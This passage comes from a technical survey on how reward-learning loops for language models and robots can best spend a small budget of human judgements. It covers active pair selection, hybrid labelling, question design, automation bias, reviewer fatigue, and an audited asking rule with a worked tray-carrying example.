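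Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues reversed labels because both datasets contain many annotation errors, which tend to fall among the pairs that their method picks. They tested the effect by training language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on the altered labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the outputs, so by one model's standard the reversals removed more errors than they added.

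They also made a very high accuracy possible. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, cite an agreement rate of 63% between annotators on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. If annotators are interchangeable and agree that rarely, even a perfect forecast of the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label at most about 75% of the time. An accuracy of 89.6% is therefore impossible on individual labels like these, and the figure measures agreement with a cleaned-up standard.

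The more serious problem is that reward models both cleaned up the standard and chose the cases. Where people's preferences differed from what such a model could learn, the reversal tended to remove the difference before the test began. Those differences are a large part of why a reward loop needs people. In real use, people would probably also answer less consistently on the doubtful pairs than on average, and the method would repeat each of those answers four times. The results show that a few labels can recover a standard that a reward model can represent, but they are much weaker evidence that 6% of the labels can replace the judgement of actual people.

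Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples to label, have long used replayed answers. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a paper on marking noun phrases in text, points out that most experiments copy their answers from a finished dataset, which assumes that the annotator could follow its conventions perfectly. In its own experiment, seven graduate students answered live and rested during the three minutes or so that the program needed to select each batch.

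### Predicting what a mix of labels is worth

Another approach estimates the value of a whole set of human labels instead of ranking single cases. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built HyPER, a system that routes some comparisons to people and the rest to a language model. They first collected MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4.

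Miranda (2024) explains how the prediction works in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project. Each training example is a mix of human and model labels, described by counts such as how many comparisons with long prompts, or with two very similar outputs, went to people. A quadratic regression uses these counts to predict the RewardBench score of a reward model trained on that mix. The system then generates many candidate mixes, predicts each one's score without training a reward model on it, and keeps the mix with the highest predicted score.

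The squared terms allow the value of an extra label of one kind to fall as the number of such labels grows. Suppose the predicted score is $70 + 4n - 0.5n^2$, where $n$ is the number of human labels, in thousands, on moderately complex prompts. The first thousand labels add 3.5 points, the fourth thousand adds 0.5, and a fifth would lower the score. A rule that scores each comparison separately can't represent this decline.

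The chosen mixes produced reward models that did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained only on human labels or only on model labels. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2–3%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gain would naturally be largest on the benchmark the predictor learned to optimise.

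Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. As in learning to defer, a designer who sends people only the hardest cases may waste much of the budget.

HyPER is difficult to use in a new loop, because the predictor needs many trained reward models and a dataset with both kinds of label. Its estimates also depend on the labellers, so a judge much better than GPT-4 would presumably change which prompts are worth a person's time.

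Dividing the budget between human and model data is less successful without choosing which cases humans should label. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 and that one written and labelled by models costs one or two cents. They spent $13,000 on mixtures of the two, with 95–99% of the money going to human data. On average, nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. Their mixtures joined separate datasets, whereas HyPER chooses a labeller for each comparison within one dataset. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data would do better.

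### When random choice does as well

The strongest evidence against clever selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a rule picks pairs of responses, a judge labels them and the policy trains on the results. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write. It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much training has raised a response's probability.

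Active selection barely improved win rate over random pairs, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5, and it took about 20 times as long per cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already relevant to what it needs to learn, so a random sample of them provides enough variety.

The extra computing time matters less when people do the labelling. If a random cycle takes one minute of computing and an active one takes 20, the difference is small compared with the roughly four hours a person needs to make 50 comparisons at five minutes each. But a slower rule is worth using only if it chooses better pairs, and the active rule didn't choose better pairs than random selection.

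Active selection helped most clearly in runs prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The results varied widely between runs because some collapsed and others didn't. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

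The collapses also show how a designer could misjudge the value of human labels. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting model while their benchmark accuracy fell by over ten points. A designer who looked only at win rate would have kept buying labels, whereas a separate capability test would have revealed the loss of accuracy.

These experiments tested only one active rule, and models supplied all the labels. They justify treating random choice as a serious competitor, but they don't show that every other rule would fail.

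### Large gaps or near-ties

Two later papers did beat random choice, but they give apparently opposite advice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. For each prompt, 30 language models write responses, and an ensemble of small reward models predicts each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then picks two of the responses, a judge labels them, and the ensemble is retrained.

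The researchers compared rules by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the data each one produced. The table gives the gain over that model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Pair it selects | Mean gain on four general benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain result | 0.016 | 0.297 |
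| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's, with no labelling | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two rules that used uncertainty and sought large gaps between responses gave better results on the general benchmarks with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random choice did with 60,000. Older rules, which look for uncertain pairs or for the best response, did worse than random choice on these benchmarks. They often paired two strong responses, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

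The last row suggests that these gains are a poor guide to where to spend human judgement. DeltaQwen uses no annotator and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It had the highest average on the general benchmarks, although it was poor for training reward models. A pair with an obvious winner can be a very good training example even if its label isn't worth a person's time, because a judge model or even a rule of thumb can supply the label. A language model did all the labelling in this experiment, so the savings are in model calls.

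Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties instead. Their aim is a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair. If $\hat g$ is the estimated difference in reward between the two outputs and $D$ is the margin of error on that estimate, their simpler method asks about the pair with the highest

$$D - |\hat g|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 with a margin of error of 2, and another has a difference of 0.2 with a margin of 1. The first pair's winner is already clear, since the true difference probably lies between 1 and 5. Its priority is −1 and the second pair's is 0.8, so the second pair should go to a human first. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first pair instead.

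They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, $d$ unrelated pairs all have a difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that uses only the margin of error needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

But about half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means people prefer the better output 52.5% of the time. If the loop picked the wrong winner there, the policy would be barely any worse.

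Zhao and Jun found that their simpler method gave more accurate reward models than random choice and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs on HH-RLHF with the original human labels. They trained only a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, which makes the margin of error easy to calculate. Gleave and Irving's method, which similarly favoured close calls, had not significantly beaten random choice on summaries, so Zhao and Jun's advantage may depend on their simple set-up or on accounting for the margin of error.

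### Wrong labels and informative pairs

Much of the conflict between these results arises because the studies use human labels for two different purposes. In RLTHF and HyPER, comparisons that no person labels keep a model's label and stay available for training, so a human label is valuable if it replaces a wrong one. In the other three studies, the loop trains only on the pairs it selects, so a label is valuable if the model learns something new from the pair.

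| Study | Pairs that nobody selects | Pairs the method favours | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | Can keep a model's label | Those whose label looks wrong | Replayed human answers, a fifth to a quarter of them reversed |
| Miranda and colleagues | Keep a model's label | Kinds of prompt on which people help most | Crowdworkers and GPT-4 |
| Oh and colleagues | Drop out | Uncertain prompts, large differences in implicit reward | Models |
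| Melikidze and colleagues | Drop out | Large predicted gaps in quality | A language model |
| Zhao and Jun | Drop out | Near-ties with a wide margin of error | Replayed human answers |

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, provide the clearest test of the difference, because they gave rules of both kinds the same correction job. A small language model predicted the preferences of many different personas, and each method could replace 20% of the predictions with true answers. Their own method, WAPA, estimates how wrong each prediction is. If the small model gives output A a probability $p$ of winning and three stronger models give it $\mu$ on average, the expected squared error is

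$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If the small model predicts 90% and the stronger models predict 30%, $s$ is 0.57. If the small model predicts 50%, $s$ is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. WAPA therefore requests a human judgement first on the confident prediction that differs from the stronger models' predictions, while a rule based on the small model's own uncertainty starts with the 50% prediction.

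On one of the four main datasets, these are the shares of the original error that each rule removed, calculated from the published scores:

| Rule for choosing 20% of the comparisons | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Active preference learning | 5% |
| Random | 20% |
| Small model's own uncertainty | 27% |
| WAPA | 47% |
| Best possible choice, knowing all the answers | 82% |

Choosing pairs at random removes a fifth of the error because it replaces a fifth of the predictions. Active preference learning does much worse because it picks the pairs the model is most certain about, and those predictions are usually right already. It belongs to the same family of methods that Oh and colleagues tested. It can be harmless for picking training pairs and still be very poor at finding mistakes.

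The better labels also led to better policies. Policies trained on WAPA's labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on the small model's predictions alone and training on all the true answers. But the preferences in this test were synthetic. In a small exploratory check, 13 people ranked WAPA's responses above those from random choice for how well they suited the personas.

Ding and colleagues also show that a budget is divided among people as well as among cases. When they doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas, more than a third of the questions went to that group. Its score rose by 9–10 points, while the average across all personas fell. When a loop's reward has to serve several groups, someone needs to set those weights, because a rule that only minimises total error sets them by default.

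In most reward loops, a judge already labels everything, so it is more relevant to use people to correct those labels. The designer should send people the labels that are most likely to be wrong and that affect a decision, then compare the result with that of a random selection of the same size. If the loop will discard the items people don't label, variety matters more and random selection is harder to beat.

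### Spending early or late

A designer can use the answers from a first batch of comparisons to choose the second. Suppose a judge mislabels 40% of comparisons about coding and 5% of all others, coding makes up a fifth of the data, and the budget is 200 human labels. Labelling 200 comparisons at random would expose about 24 of the judge's errors. If the designer labels 100 at random, sees that the errors cluster in coding, and then labels 100 coding comparisons, the total is about 52.

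Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also found that, by the fourth round, spreading the labels over several batches gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than using them all at once. Reducing the batch size from 8% to 4% of the data in use brought no significant further benefit. Since each batch requires another training run and another wait for human labels, they recommend about two batches. They also advise repeating human labels more often and filtering model labels more strictly in early rounds than in late ones.

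The best rule for choosing questions may change as labels accumulate. In Zhao and Jun's experiments, which used batches of 50, spreading questions widely did well at first and then stalled, while always asking about the closest call started slowly and caught up. The first batch should therefore cover many kinds of case, and later ones can concentrate on doubtful labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) similarly found that choosing pairs by information gain worked best on a tight budget, while another method gave better rankings when labels were almost unlimited.

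A small first batch of human judgements is a poor training set by itself. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to summarise using only human comparisons, its win rate fell from 41% with no training to 20% after 230 comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. A few hundred dollars of model-generated data raised the same model's win rate above the highest it reached with human data. Early human judgements are usually more useful for correcting a judge's labels. They can also improve the judge directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes up to eight comparisons from a trusted set as worked examples in the prompt for its labelling models, so one careful answer can influence many later labels.

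A reward loop should also save some judgements for the new mistakes that each revised policy may make, which experiments on fixed datasets can't test. It shouldn't save too many, because early judgements influence every later round. With 500 judgements, a reasonable plan would be to use 200 before the first long run, 200 once the policy's outputs have clearly changed, and 100 for unexpected problems. These proportions are a guess, and a designer should change them if the first batch reveals very few or very many errors.

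The loop doesn't have to use its whole budget of human judgements. In the five-round experiment on HH-RLHF, each batch contained about 1,600 comparisons, or 134 hours at five minutes each. The first batch raised accuracy by 4.9 points, the fourth by 2.9 and the fifth by 0.1.

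## Choosing the question and allowing for the person's mistakes

A budget of 500 human judgements yields less information than it seems to if the person can't tell the options apart or just agrees with the verdict already on the screen. The form of a question determines how much the loop can learn from the answer, and how the loop presents the question affects how often the answer is wrong.

### Questions that are too hard to answer

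*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. At the start, it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A popular method called volume removal looks for the question that should rule out the most possibilities. It splits the range in half by asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference too small to see.

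The problem lies in what the method maximises, which works out as

$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability that the robot assigns to answer $q$. With two options, the highest possible value is 0.5, and a question reaches it whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. That is true of a question that would neatly separate owners who like speed from those who don't, but also of one that shows the same movement twice. Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always get the top score. Volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually settles on one that scores a little lower and happens to be more informative.

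Information gain accounts for how hard a question is to answer by subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. Suppose the owner picks the speed closer to their ideal 51% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, and 90% of the time when choosing between 3 and 7. Volume removal rates the two questions equally because both split the range in half, but the information gain is about 0.0003 bits for the first and 0.53 bits for the second.

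In the researchers' test, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot. Each set of 30 questions contained 15 from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from the answers to them.

A loop can also offer "about equal" as an answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' formula, a person chooses this option 46% of the time when two behaviours are equally good and 10% of the time when their rewards differ by 3. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had the option. The real participants didn't have it, but it is easy to include, and several such answers in a row are a good reason to stop asking about that kind of pair.

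All of this depends on a model of which choices people find easy. In the standard model, a choice is easy if the two options differ greatly in reward, but such a choice can still be hard because people can't see some important differences.

### What a person can't see in a video

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of trained robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Contact force is hard to judge from a video. One Assistax robot scored well at scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

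The low figures are partly due to flaws in the score, not just the raters' mistakes. On HumanoidBench, nine policies earned over 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote a simple program that hopped backwards and earned a comparable reward for walking. In that case the raters were right to disagree with the score. With only two raters, both of them authors, the exact correlations don't mean much, but the examples are convincing.

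Before a loop sends a video to a person, it should check whether success depends on something the video doesn't show, such as force, exact speed or a command the robot was given, and display that information next to the video. It should also ask separately whether the robot did the task and whether it did so in an acceptable way. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 on the first question and 0.54 on the second, so one person's answer to the second question predicts other people's answers less well.

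### Comparisons, rankings and written corrections

A comparison is the simplest question, but it makes poor use of the viewer's time. The table shows the most information each form of answer could carry if every answer were equally likely beforehand and the person never made a mistake.

| Question | Recordings to watch | Most information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 bit |
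| Which of these six is best, and which is worst? | 6 | 4.9 bits |
| Rank these six | 6 | 9.5 bits |
| What should change in this one? | 1 | No fixed limit |

Of the first three, a full ranking gives the most information per recording, but much of that information is about the order of the middling candidates, which are the hardest to separate and the least likely to matter. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks only for the best and the worst. Its loop, In-Context Preference Learning, has five rounds. In each round, a language model writes six rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and a person watches six videos. The next prompt includes the best and worst rewards and a record of how their components changed during training. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners at the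 end takes four more, for a total of 49 comparisons.

With simulated answers, methods that learn a reward model from scratch did worse on all seven of the harder tasks, even with 15,000 comparisons. The language model's advantage comes mostly from what it already knows, since it wrote good rewards for many of these tasks without feedback. A fairer measure of the questions' value is the improvement over the best reward the model wrote without feedback. That improvement averaged 27.4% with simulated answers and 18.4% when five volunteers chose instead.

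Much of the volunteers' average gain came from one task, flying a quadcopter. Without it, the gain was about 9% with real people and 21% with simulated ones. The two experiments also used different versions of GPT-4, so people's mistakes may not explain the whole difference. On two tasks, the volunteers' choices added only about 1%. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it had followed them.

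The method looks more useful for a goal that has no formula. Two other volunteers guided a humanoid that was meant to jump like a human. Early versions jumped by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body first. A clear majority of twenty further volunteers preferred the guided jump to one produced without feedback.

When all six candidates share a fault, a person can point it out in a sentence but not by picking the best one. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm with remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The system represents movements and remarks as lists of numbers, and adding a remark's numbers to a movement's gives an imagined movement with that change. The reward model learns to score the imagined movement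 above both the original and the movements that other remarks would have produced. The second comparison assumes that people mention whatever bothers them most.

An earlier conference paper on the same project, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), reports a study in which ten people each answered 20 language questions and 20 comparison questions while a real robot arm learned to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They rated the language version 23.9% higher on average, and each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing, probably because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine people called the language version time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language, so a tired person may prefer clicking to typing.

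In a further study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues used information gain to choose which movement to show, and this raised ratings by another 8.31% over a random choice. The system first needed 321 recorded movements and about 500 sentences, and it may not understand a remark about an object that wasn't in those recordings. Loops that rewrite reward code can avoid this preparation by putting the remark in the language model's prompt, as Text2Reward does.

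### Asking what the goal means

Sometimes the person hasn't yet decided what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people when an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was being "respectful". Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, works as follows:

1. It groups recorded behaviours by similarity and shows one from each group, and the person comments on whether it is respectful and why.
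2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The person responds, and goes through the examples again if their definition has changed.
4. The system asks about the behaviour it is least sure how to classify.

The language model then judges new behaviour with the whole conversation in its prompt. It matched each person's later labels with 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The same model scored 59% when it had people's comments on examples but no dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the model scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

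The dialogues took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants also labelled 50 cases each, at about 15 seconds a case, and the researchers trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's labels. For the apple-picking agent, the network scored 59% from eight minutes of labelling, clearly less than the dialogue. For the car, it scored 79% from seven minutes of labelling, well above the dialogue's 65%. The car dilemmas were lists of 26 features, which suits a small network. A current language model would probably also learn more from the dialogue than GPT-3.5 did. A dialogue seems most worthwhile at the start of a project, or when a person's comparisons contradict each other and nobody knows why.

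Seven of the 21 people changed their definition of respect enough to go through the examples again, and in interviews several said that the system's suggestions had prompted them to rethink it. Two contradictory answers from one person may therefore both be sincere. But a suggestion can also create a preference. People gave all the test labels after the dialogue, so some of the nine-point gain may come from their moving towards ideas the system had suggested.

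A loop should ask for the person's own criteria before it offers any. It should also record when the person gave each answer. If a definition changes, the loop should ask again about the earlier cases it affects. Otherwise the reward model will learn an average of what the person used to want and what they want now.

### When an expert edits the reward

A person can skip the questions and change the reward code directly, but experts make mistakes doing this too. In the experiment with the hungry and thirsty agent, Booth and colleagues also checked for overfitting, where a reward works well with the learning algorithm its designer used but not with others. The experts tried about four rewards each. Twenty-two of them tried several and settled on one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Of those 22, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard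 algorithms. In one case, the agent was fed for 138,092 steps during training with the rejected reward and 1,031 with the chosen one.

This test makes overfitting fairly easy to find, since a rejected reward counts as evidence of it by winning with any one of the algorithms. The computer experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training on them, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, which sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. A reward that looks best after an afternoon of trial and error may therefore have succeeded mostly because of the settings used.

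The layout of the test also matters. Of the 30 experts' final rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were as far apart as possible. An expert who happened to watch the agent in an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

Before accepting a human edit, the loop should train on the edited reward with a second algorithm or different settings, test the result in several layouts, and show the person the layout where it does worst. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a way to choose such cases automatically. In one case it found, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led a self-driving car to crash. The environments it chose improved the reward faster than random or difficult-looking ones, although the designers in the test were simulated.

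### Careless answers and consistent ones

People also make ordinary labelling errors, some of which follow a pattern. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched HH-RLHF, the collection of chatbot comparisons, for labels that favoured an answer because it was long or flattering. Their method estimates how much each label increases the reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. The trusted set for flattery had only 171 comparisons. Human annotators checked 100 of the labels that the method flagged and judged 47 to be wrong.

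About half of the labels the method flagged were fine, so a loop shouldn't reverse flagged labels automatically. It should ask again, preferably with a reminder of what the comparison is about, for example that a longer answer isn't better if the extra text adds nothing. Because the method picks suspicious labels, their error rate doesn't apply to the whole collection.

Repeating a few questions gives a rough idea of how often a person slips. If someone is right with probability $a$ on every comparison and their errors are random, they will give the same answer twice with probability

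$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

When asked the same two-option question twice, a person who is right 90% of the time gives the same answer 82% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time does so 68% of the time. If the answers match in 82% of 50 repeats, that suggests an accuracy of around 86–93%. The loop can use this estimate of accuracy as $q$ in the rule for handing over a decision. It should swap the two options and wait before repeating a question, because the person may otherwise remember what they chose.

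Repeating questions can't reveal consistent errors, such as always preferring the longer answer, so the loop also needs a second person or a trusted set like the one Min and colleagues used. The same errors can also make checks on the reward unreliable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward matches someone's preferences, and warns that the score can mislead the designer if the stated preferences aren't what the person really believes.

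### Showing or hiding the judge's verdict

Showing reviewers the automated judge's verdict can lead them to repeat its mistakes, because people tend to accept a displayed verdict even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. The clearest measurements come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

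| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The damage would be greater in a reward loop with a good trigger, because it sends people the cases on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. If half of the displayed verdicts were wrong and people behaved like these radiologists, inexperienced reviewers would be right about 50% of the time and very experienced ones 64%. The loop would then record many of the judge's mistakes as human labels and treat them as more reliable in training.

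The simplest remedy is to hide the judge's verdict, but this also withholds advice that helps when it is correct. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made people do worse than they did unaided. A reasonable compromise is to collect the person's answer first, then show the verdict and let them reconsider. The loop should keep both answers and treat only the first as independent evidence. Adding the judge's reasons is not a reliable substitute, because explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to the same review.

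When people must see the machine's answer in order to correct it, the design of the form affects how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They randomly assigned some people only to mark wrong figures and others to supply the right figures as well. Those who had to supply the right figures made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong ones. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

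Rejecting a verdict should therefore take no more effort than accepting it. The loop can request the correction later or from someone else. Beck and colleagues also found that attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and that sceptics caught more errors. This is a reason not to rely only on reviewers who built the judge or are enthusiastic about it.

### How many questions to ask at once

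Too many requests can make people stop paying attention to any of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed over a million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that a medical records system showed to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

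The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that the number of requests at one time and their repetitiveness mattered more than total workload or familiarity. But the study was observational, so the clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Ignoring a reminder can also be the right decision, so acceptance is an imperfect measure of attention.

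*Public health communications and alert fatigue* found a similar effect on memory, with each extra message per week reducing the odds that health workers could recall a message's content by 41.2%. At that rate, an even chance of recall would fall to about 37%. Reviewers of medical alerts often recommend grading them by urgency, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites only single-site studies that found this feasible. For a reward loop, grading would mean interrupting someone only when an expensive training run depends on the answer, and saving other questions for the next session.

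None of these studies gives a limit for comparing robot videos or chatbot answers. The robot experiments by Bıyık and by Hirota and their colleagues used 20 to 30 questions at a time, which is a sensible starting cap. The loop should remove near-duplicate questions, except for the few repeats needed to measure consistency, and spread those repeats over the session. If people contradict themselves more often towards the end, the cap is too high.

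## Assembling an asking rule and auditing it

A complete rule has to apply the triggers, probabilities and costs in a sensible order, because the answer to one question can make another pointless. For example, asking which of two robots did a task better is useless until someone has decided what counts as doing the task. The following example uses an invented loop and illustrative numbers.

The loop trains a simulated robot to carry a tray of cups to a table. It runs for four rounds and trains five candidates in each, which makes ten comparisons per round and 40 in total. People have time for 12 judgements. Eight are for cases that set off a trigger, and four are for an audit sample, which the loop draws at random from the comparisons it did not escalate.

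At five minutes each, 12 judgements take an hour, and labelling all 40 comparisons would take three hours and 20 minutes. For a single important run, a designer might as well label everything. The rule becomes worthwhile when the loop runs many times.

### The rule

Two judges compare every pair in both orders. The leader is the candidate that currently ranks first.

```
triggered = 8, audits = 4

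in each of 4 rounds:
    train 5 candidates; judges compare all 10 pairs

    1. Success measure
       if there is none, or if success and the judges'
       rating differ by more than 0.4:
           ask the designer what counts as success
           rescore the candidates

    2. Run
       if reward rose but success did not:
           ask what is wrong with the leader's behaviour

    3. Cases
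       for each pair that includes the leader:
           p = chance that the judges' verdict is right
           (lower if the judges disagree)

    4. Cost
       value = 20 * (0.9 - p) - 1
       ask about the pairs with the highest value first,
       while value > 0 and triggered questions remain

    5. Audit
       ask about 1 random pair that was not escalated
```

Step 4 uses the earlier threshold formula, assuming a person who is right 90% of the time, a penalty of 20 for an error and a penalty of 1 for a question. With these values, the loop asks when $p$ is below 85%. The values of $p$ come from comparisons that people labelled before the run. Step 3 covers only the leader's four pairs because the others are unlikely to change which reward the loop keeps. The audit can pick any pair that the loop didn't escalate, including pairs it would have escalated with a larger budget.

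The person should answer triggered and audit questions in the same session, without knowing which is which or what the judges decided. What the loop does next depends on the answer:

| Answer | Next step |
|---|---|
| The person agrees with the judges | Accept the verdict and store the label |
| The person overturns a triggered verdict | Use the person's answer and rank the candidates again |
| The person describes a fault in the behaviour | Revise the reward |
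| The designer changes what counts as success | Change the success test and rescore the recordings |
| Two people overturn an audited verdict | Recalibrate by lowering $p$ for similar cases |
| The designer rejects every candidate or can't define success | Halt |
| Two audits in one run reveal confirmed errors | Halt |

If the judges were wrong on 5% of unescalated pairs, only 1.4% of runs would have two or more errors in four audits, so halting when that happens is reasonable. A single error would be much less surprising, since 19% of runs would have at least one.

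The loop may stop asking triggered questions when the designer trusts the success measure, the run shows no warning signs and no pair has a positive value. It should resume asking them if the reward, the judges or the task changes. Audits should continue as long as the loop keeps revising the reward, and unused triggered questions can become extra audits. If the loop uses up its triggered questions while a valuable one is still unasked, it should keep the previous reward and report the open question.

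### One run of the tray loop

In round 1, the leading candidate gets the tray to the table in 92% of trials, but the judges rate its behaviour 0.30 out of 1. The loop asks the designer, who sees that most of the cups have fallen over and says that a delivery counts only if every cup stays upright. The software rescores the recordings without new training, and a different candidate takes the lead with 35% success. One of its pairs has a $p$ of 70%, so asking about it is worth 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3. The person agrees with the judges on that pair and on the audit.

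In round 2, the reward rises by half but success falls to 33%. The designer watches the leader as it circles beside the table, collecting a bonus for keeping the tray level. Two pairs have a $p$ of 60% and 80%, so questions about them are worth 5 and 1, and the loop asks both. The person overturns the first verdict, so the loop builds the next round on a different candidate and gives the bonus only when the robot gets closer to the table. The audit finds no error, and the loop has used five of its eight triggered questions.

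No trigger fires in round 3. In the audit, however, the person prefers the slower robot because the faster one stops so abruptly that the cups nearly fall. Both judges had preferred the faster one. The person could be wrong. If the judges are right on 95% of such pairs, the person is right on 90% and their errors are independent, they will disagree 14% of the time, and the person will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. The loop therefore uses a triggered question to ask a second person, who also prefers the slower robot. This raises the probability that the judges were wrong to 81%.

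As a precaution, the loop lowers $p$ from 92% to 75% for verdicts that favour a faster robot. None of the round 3 leader's wins came from such verdicts, so it stays in the lead. In round 4, two of the new leader's wins come from such verdicts, and the loop uses its last two triggered questions on them. The person agrees with the judges both times and on the final audit, so the loop accepts the leader and sends it to the designer for approval.

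Without the audit in round 3, the loop would not have asked either of the last two questions, because both judges had made the same mistake with high confidence and no trigger could have revealed it.

### What a clean audit shows

Four audits in one run are enough to find an occasional error but not to show that errors are rare. If a fraction $r$ of the unescalated verdicts is wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits find no error is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

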